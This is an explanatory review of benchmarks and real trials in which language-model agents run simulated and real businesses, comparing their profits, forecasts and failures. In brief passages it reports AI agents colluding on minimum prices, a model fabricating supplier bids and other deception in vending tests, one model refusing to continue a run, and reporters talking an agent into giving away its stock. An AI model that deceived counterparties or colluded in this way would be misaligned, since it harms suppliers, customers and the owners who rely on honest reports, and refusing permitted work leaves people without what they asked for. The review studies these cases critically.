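In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) measured how AI-run firms affect one another. Eight agents, each based on a different language model, ran identical companies in one simulated market for 500 days. Once a week they could change their prices, stock orders, marketing, research and customer service. They could see public prices but not their rivals' accounts. Customers followed a programmed formula and could choose not to buy, so total sales were not fixed.

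To measure an agent's effect on the others, the researchers replaced it with a fixed set of operating rules and ran the market again. The other seven agents kept the same companies and faced the same random conditions, but could behave differently. An agent's effect on a rival is the rival's result with the agent in the market minus the rival's result with the rules in the agent's place. The table gives averages over three sets of random conditions.

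| Agent | Own result compared with the rules | Effect on the seven rivals together | Effect on the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$350,000 | +$467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$55,000 | −$518,000 | −$573,000 |

Astra and Sol both did better than the rules. With Sol in the market, rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting their spending, whereas with Astra they saved more than they lost. Most firms did badly whoever they faced, with losses in 145 of the 216 company results.

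Effects on particular rivals were far less regular. Yan and colleagues observed each of the 56 pairs of agent and rival five times, and the average effect was larger than its standard deviation in only four pairs. About five pairs would meet that test if every effect were random noise with an average of zero. In three runs with the same agents and random conditions, Sol's effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash was a gain of $112,000, then a loss of $125,000, then a loss of $207,000. A firm that had learned from the first run would have expected the wrong reaction in the other two.

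In one of the four pairs, which resembles the two cafés, Doubao Seed 1.8 followed DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes added further discounts. Overall performance was also easier to predict than reactions, since Astra came first in all three runs under the same conditions. These agents were language models that made decisions directly, without a trained world model of their rivals. Human managers might be more or less consistent.

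### Agreements that do not hold

The agents in CEO Arena couldn't send each other messages. In a 2026 competitive test by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, agents managing rival vending machines agreed on minimum prices and then charged less. Such an agreement between real firms would usually be illegal.

The cafés' profits show why these agreements are fragile. If both have agreed to charge $10 and one cuts to $9, it earns an extra $50 in the week the other takes to respond, then $70 less in every later week than if it had kept the agreement. A patient agent should therefore keep the agreement, except in the last week of a simulation, when it has no later profits to lose. But if each agent expects the other to break the agreement in the last week, it has a reason to break it a week earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each week before that. A world model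 trained while the agreement held would contain no sign that the agreement was about to end.

### Reactions regular enough to learn

Reactions are easiest to learn when many people react independently and none of them gains by surprising the firm. If each of 10,000 customers independently has a 30% chance of waiting for a sale, the share who wait will be between 29% and 31% about 97% of the time. But a single rival with a 30% chance of matching a price cut will either match it or not, and the firm's profit depends on which. The square-root law is probably regular partly because a large number of traders are involved.

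Even the customers' 30% applies only to the present timetable of sales. A chain can deal with this by testing whole policies instead of single actions. For six months, it could hold a sale every fourth week in a randomly chosen half of its shops and no sales in the rest. Customers would have time to learn the timetable, so the result would include the effect of those who wait for a sale. This answers the Lucas critique for policies that a firm can try in many places at once, if the shops don't share customers or rivals.

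A rival that follows a fixed rule, such as matching the lowest price in town every Monday, is also predictable as long as it keeps the rule. But if the shop uses the rule to lead the rival into losses, the rival has a reason to change it. A rival's response to a move that no firm has made before is closer to Knight's uncertainty than to risk.

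## How well AI agents run simulated and real businesses

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can run a firm by putting them in charge of one, mostly in simulations. Andon Labs has also had agents run real shops. These agents are language models, not learners like MuZero or Dreamer. They start with what they learned from text and adapt during a test by reading data, keeping notes and writing programs. The results are therefore direct evidence about the third view, but only indirect evidence about model-based reinforcement learning.

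### A software company in a simulator

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) describe a detailed simulation they built at Princeton University. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 days. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

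Each simulated week, the agent can use 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, paying for product development, adding computing capacity and negotiating with large customers. It can also search 19 tables of company data and write its own programs. At the start of each week, the test software clears the record of the agent's actions, leaving the agent only its instructions and a memory file that it edits itself.

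The customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum standard of quality, which rises with the price. Within that budget, the customer will subscribe if

Q ≥ q(C)

where Q is the quality the customer experiences and q(C) is the lowest quality the customer will accept at price C. Suppose a customer will accept a quality of 40 at $12 a month but wants 60 at $25. If the product's quality is 50, the company can sell to this customer at $12 but not at $25. The agent never sees these thresholds and has to infer them from subscriptions, cancellations, support requests and complaints on a simulated social network.

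The number of potential new customers in a group each day is random, with an average of

reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × reaction to the company's posts × demand surge × (advertising + referrals)

Because these factors multiply, a rise in one can hide a fall in another. If the company's reputation falls by 20% while a surge raises demand by 25%, the number of new customers stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The agent may not notice the damage until the surge ends.

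Customers' preferences also drift, and the economy moves through a cycle that the agent sees only in averages published late. From time to time, a competitor raises the quality that all customers expect, by at least

max(b, uH)

Here b is a random amount, H is the general improvement in NovaMind's product that the competitor has not yet matched, and u is a random fraction between 0.2 and 0.5. If NovaMind is 10 points ahead, the competitor's next move cancels at least 2 to 5 points of that lead. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy.

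NovaMind's agent faces unknown parameters, hidden state and non-stationarity at once, which makes its task a harder test of business judgement than Go or Minecraft.

### Most of the companies lost money

Chen and colleagues tested 16 language models, running each one three times. They report each model's best run.

| | Bankruptcies in three runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
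| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
| Fixed rule, without a language model | – | $15.8 million |
| Estimated ceiling | – | $2.2 billion |

Only the first three models ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy.

These figures are revised. The June project page, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), listed GPT-5.5 among the models that finished above the starting balance. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that the fixed rule beat nearly all the models, whereas in the revision it beat all of them. The June page also says that one of Fable 5's runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in Fable 5's place in the other two runs.

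The best of three runs is a poor guide to what an owner could expect. All the runs used the same random seed, which keeps the simulator's chance events as similar as possible from run to run, but GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Its average is $3.8 million if each bankruptcy counts as zero. An owner might reasonably prefer Qwen 3.7 Max, which lost most of the money but never went bankrupt.

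The score also counts only cash, so an agent gets no credit for customers who would keep paying after day 500. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 lost all its customers partway through the simulation and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420, while Fable 5 kept a smaller group into the final week. A buyer would pay very different prices for these companies. An agent that knows the end date has good reason to stop investing and collect what it can.

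The $2.2 billion ceiling makes the agents look worse than they were. Chen and colleagues added up what all 26 customer groups would pay at the highest prices they would accept, subtracted the costs, and multiplied the result by 0.49 to allow for delays and other friction. They describe it as an estimate of headroom, not a strategy anyone has carried out. It assumes spending $424 million on improvements for particular groups, about $850,000 a day on average, but NovaMind starts with only $1 million. The fixed rule is a better comparison because it actually earned $15.8 million from the same starting point.

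### Why a fixed rule earned more

Under this simple rule, the business offers three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and never changes the prices. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for one customer group, $200 a day on general development and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to that group. It also spends five cents a day per subscriber on customer support, with a minimum of $100. Each week it adjusts computing capacity to recent use, and it stops the optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It ignores market research, social media and large corporate customers.

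This spending is risky because, without any revenue, it would bring the company down to its $100,000 floor within about 130 days. An agent that cut back as its cash fell would have saved money but lost the later growth. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, repeatedly spent less and waited, and finished its best run with $71,000.

However, the comparison is unfair to the agents in two ways. Chen and colleagues chose the rule by trying 24 versions for the full 500 days each (12,000 days in total), with the same random seed as the agents, and keeping the one that made the most money. The rule also advertises on the best channel for the chosen group, which it looks up in a simulator table that the agents could not see.

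The result still matters for the first view. Chen and colleagues tried out policies in the simulator and kept the best, as an agent with a perfect world model could do before its first day in business. The crude rule they chose this way beat language models that could analyse databases and write forecasts but could not try out policies beforehand. This is evidence that an accurate model is very valuable, but not that a firm could obtain one, because Chen and colleagues had the real rules of NovaMind's market.

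A MuZero-style agent could practice far more. At one decision a week, it would need about 700,000 runs of the simulator to make as many decisions as MuZero Reanalyze made in each Atari game. If it then beat the fixed rule, that would show it had learned NovaMind's market. Testing whether it could learn an unfamiliar market would require giving it only one attempt in a simulator with different rules.

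### Forecasts made by the agents

Every week, Chen and colleagues asked each agent to predict its cash four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all of which went bankrupt in every run.

An agent can make its cash easy to predict by doing very little, but this doesn't seem to explain Fable 5's accuracy. In its best run, it had spent the balance down to about $626,000 by day 30. Its forecasts had to account for its own plans as well as the market. The comparison covers only five models, which is too few to establish that better forecasts caused the better results.

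The agents wrote programs to make some of the forecasts. On day 231, Opus 4.8 counted how many customers in different categories had renewed. On one plan, 20 of 680 customers who had joined by day 70 had cancelled (3%), compared with 676 of 1,405 less established customers (48%). It then applied these rates to the customers due to renew the following week.

That program predicts what customers will do but doesn't compare actions. A program that Fable 5 wrote on day 469 comes closer to a world model. It calculated the company's cash over the remaining weeks if 90%, 85%, 65% or 40% of customers renewed. At 40%, it assumed the company would respond by switching to a cheaper version of the product and cutting its support budget, so the agent could use the program to work out in advance what a change of plan would save.

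This result is encouraging for combining the first and third views. Nobody told the agents which model to build, and they started without any records from NovaMind. But Fable 5's estimate of how many customers would stay after a change came from its own assumptions, and the simulator didn't penalize it for being wrong about options it didn't choose.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well the agents found the best advertising channel for each customer group, which they could learn only from past results. Random choice would put 20% of spending on the best channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better, while the three weaker models did worse. Fable 5 also put 88% of its development budget into improvements for particular groups, which the competitor copies more slowly. Opus 4.8 put in 51% and Grok 4.20 put in 11%.

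### Changing the competitor, the time limit and the software

To test the effect of competition, Chen and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 against weaker competitors, against one that did not react to the agent, and with no competitor. The agent generally did better against weaker competitors, and it did much better with none.

This result is consistent with agents struggling to keep up with a changing market. But a market without a competitor is also more profitable for an agent that never adapts, because its product improvements keep their full value. Running the fixed rule without a competitor would help to separate the two explanations. If the rule's profit rose as much as the agent's, the competitor's main effect would be to make the market less profitable rather than harder to understand.

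In a second experiment, the researchers told the agents to maximise cash over 50 days instead of 500. None of the models tested finished above $1 million. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle to coordinate decisions even for a short-term goal. Fifty days may also be too short to recover the cost of winning customers, who pay once a month.

The software around the model also made a large difference. Fable 5 earned less when it ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less in Codex. Both programs are designed for software engineering, and the agents took fewer steps per simulated day in both. A low score may therefore reflect the program's effect on how the agent works as well as the model's ability.

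### Investing in the old technology or the new one

NovaMind's agent manages one product. Allen and McDonald tested a choice closer to what strategy scholars study, using Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight periods and divides the research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and an emerging one, which brings in the rest. Spending on the emerging technology reduces profit now but may increase it later.

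The researchers ran the simulation hundreds of times with 34 language models and compared the results with past scores of 249 MBA students at an American business school. They disguised the names in the simulation so that the models could not rely on anything they had read about it. The score combined total profit, total revenue and revenue from the new technology at the end of the simulation.

Scores rose from GPT-3.5 to the reasoning models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, from the second half of 2025, scored below both the students and the earlier models. The later models tended to make high profits from the established technology and neglect the new one, which Allen and McDonald say explains part of the decline.

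They suggest that developers may be improving their models for other tests in ways that weaken this kind of judgement. The models kept getting better at mathematics and coding over the same period, but those gains didn't carry over to this simulation. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have recovered.

The decline also depends on how the researchers score players. Suppose a player is one standard deviation above the average student on total profit, equal on total revenue and two below on final revenue from the new technology. If the three measures count equally, the player's score is a third of a standard deviation below average. An owner who cared only about profit over those eight periods would rate the same player one standard deviation above average.

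Allen and McDonald have good reason to reward the new technology in the battery score, because a real company would continue after the eighth period. Their score penalises a profitable company with no future, whereas CEO-Bench gives full marks to a company with plenty of cash and no customers. An agent could therefore do well on one and badly on the other, even if it predicted results equally well in both.

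### Contracts and vending machines

Other simulations test narrower skills. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a small technology company for a simulated year, starting with $200,000. It chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and pays wages. With about a third of the clients, the work grows after the agent accepts a contract, until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own failures.

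Bad clients offer competitive pay, so the agent can't avoid them by looking at the price. Suppose a reliable client offers $10,000 and an unknown one offers $12,000. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment, or $4,200 on the unknown client's contract. If the unknown client has a one-third chance of being bad, and good clients' work always succeeds, the expected payment from that contract is 2/3 × $12,000 − 1/3 × $4,200 = $6,600, so the agent should take the reliable client's $10,000 contract.

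Of the 12 models tested, five made a profit on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 finished with more than $1 million. The best agents concentrated on one or two clients early, because a client's trust can cut the work on later contracts by up to half. For half of the models, bad clients made up a larger share of accepted contracts than of the market, and these clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies.

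Memory was often the problem. An agent in YC-Bench sees only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a permanent notebook, and use of the notebook was the strongest predictor of success. In about two-thirds of runs, the agent never recorded a client to avoid. The simulation's dynamics are fixed and deterministic, so an agent that kept proper records could learn from a few failures what a real firm might take years to learn.

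Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Chen and colleagues cite an average final balance of about $5,700 for Claude Fable 5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, or 11 times as much, though this is not an average of measured human results.

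High scores in this simulation sometimes come with dishonest methods. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive run but fabricated supplier bids. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, some of which had used deception, but made less money. This one comparison doesn't establish that honesty lowered the score. Invented bids are profitable only as long as suppliers believe them, and a real supplier who discovered the deception might stop doing business with the firm or sue it.

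### Real shops

With a real business, there is no doubt about whether the customers are realistic. In mid-2025, according to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small vending shop in a San Francisco office. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a network of real machines small enough that staff still monitored almost every customer interaction by hand, while other AI agents checked the rest of the output for misconduct.

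Another test took place in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. Futurism reports that one agent ran a large vending kiosk and a second acted as its chief executive, with $1,000 to start. They bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters talked the agent into giving away all its inventory, and the business was soon ruined. Few ordinary customers would try so hard, but a shop that gives things away to people with persuasive stories will attract more of them.

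In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a retail store. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the job of opening the store. After five months, $60,000 was left, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes reports from SFGate and *IEEE Spectrum*. Setup presumably accounts for some of the $40,000 drop, but revenue was also far below the cost of running the model.

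The stock included board games, soap dispensers and random paperbacks. Customers had to order drinks from Luna by telephone, even though a human clerk was at the counter. One clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna dealt with suppliers and tracked deliveries, while people did the physical work and sometimes ignored its instructions. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The same clerk called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

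Luna also managed staff. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of an attendance policy it had written and then forgotten.

Andon Labs' other shop is a café in Stockholm, which a Gemini-based agent called Mona has run since mid-April. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers. People make and serve the food. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

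Mona was much worse at routine work than at setting up the café. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that were not in any of the café's dishes. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed these mistakes to Mona forgetting earlier orders, because the model can consider only a limited amount of text at once.

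This approach is expensive and fails at a problem that firms have already solved. A conventional stock system keeps a record of everything it has ordered, and the systems at Amazon and Alibaba choose quantities better than a simple formula does. On the second view, Mona should have left the bread orders to such a system and concentrated on tasks such as permits and hiring.

By November, business had not improved. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. CEO-Bench leaves this expense out of the company's accounts. Fable 5's best run there cost $265 in model fees, or about 53 cents per simulated day, which would be a negligible expense for NovaMind.

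Having so few customers also gives Mona little data to learn from. Suppose Mona wanted to compare two prices, one of which would raise average purchases from 10 a day to 11. Even if the daily totals varied only by chance, the café would need about 165 days at each price to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 would take about eight days at each price. An agent with so little data should look for large improvements, such as a better location or a different kind of food.

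These shops are weak evidence about whether AI can run a business. A new café with a human manager may also lose money in its first months, and Andon Labs had no comparable human-managed shop to set against Luna's or Mona's. Having an AI in charge may also attract some visitors and deter others. The shops do show that good results in simulation don't guarantee profit. Claude models multiply their starting money in Vending-Bench 2, but the Claude-based agent in San Francisco has lost money, although it may not have used the same version.

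### What the authors of a simulator leave out

A simulated market can respond only to actions its designers have provided for. Chen and colleagues reduce NovaMind's product to a measure of quality because they found no reliable way to judge proposals for changing what the product does. They also leave out legal compliance, security and fundraising. An agent can combine the 34 tools in many ways, but it can't invent a new kind of product or ask investors for another $1 million.

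The simulator does contain unknown customer groups, which the agent can discover by paying for market research. This resembles the "explore" action that Halpern and colleagues added to their decision problems, but it is a very easy case, because the groups are defined in advance and research always reveals them in the same order for a given random seed. The coffee shop's owner cannot buy the idea of selling beans by subscription from such a service.

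NovaMind's competitor is also simpler than a real one. It follows a formula that raises customers' expectations, so an agent could in principle learn it and plan around it. The competitor has no aims of its own, and it would never offer to buy NovaMind or leave the market because NovaMind had become too strong.

The score also depends on the designers' theory of business. Clayton Christensen, who helped create Back Bay Battery, is best known for arguing that successful companies fail because they neglect new technologies. A player who shares that theory has an advantage in the simulation. In a real industry, the new technology might never become profitable, in which case companies would be right to ignore it.

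A simulation is less rigid when language models play the customers and suppliers, because they can respond to proposals that nobody anticipated. Chen and colleagues avoided using language models for most of NovaMind's market. They point out that in Vending-Bench, a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would accept.
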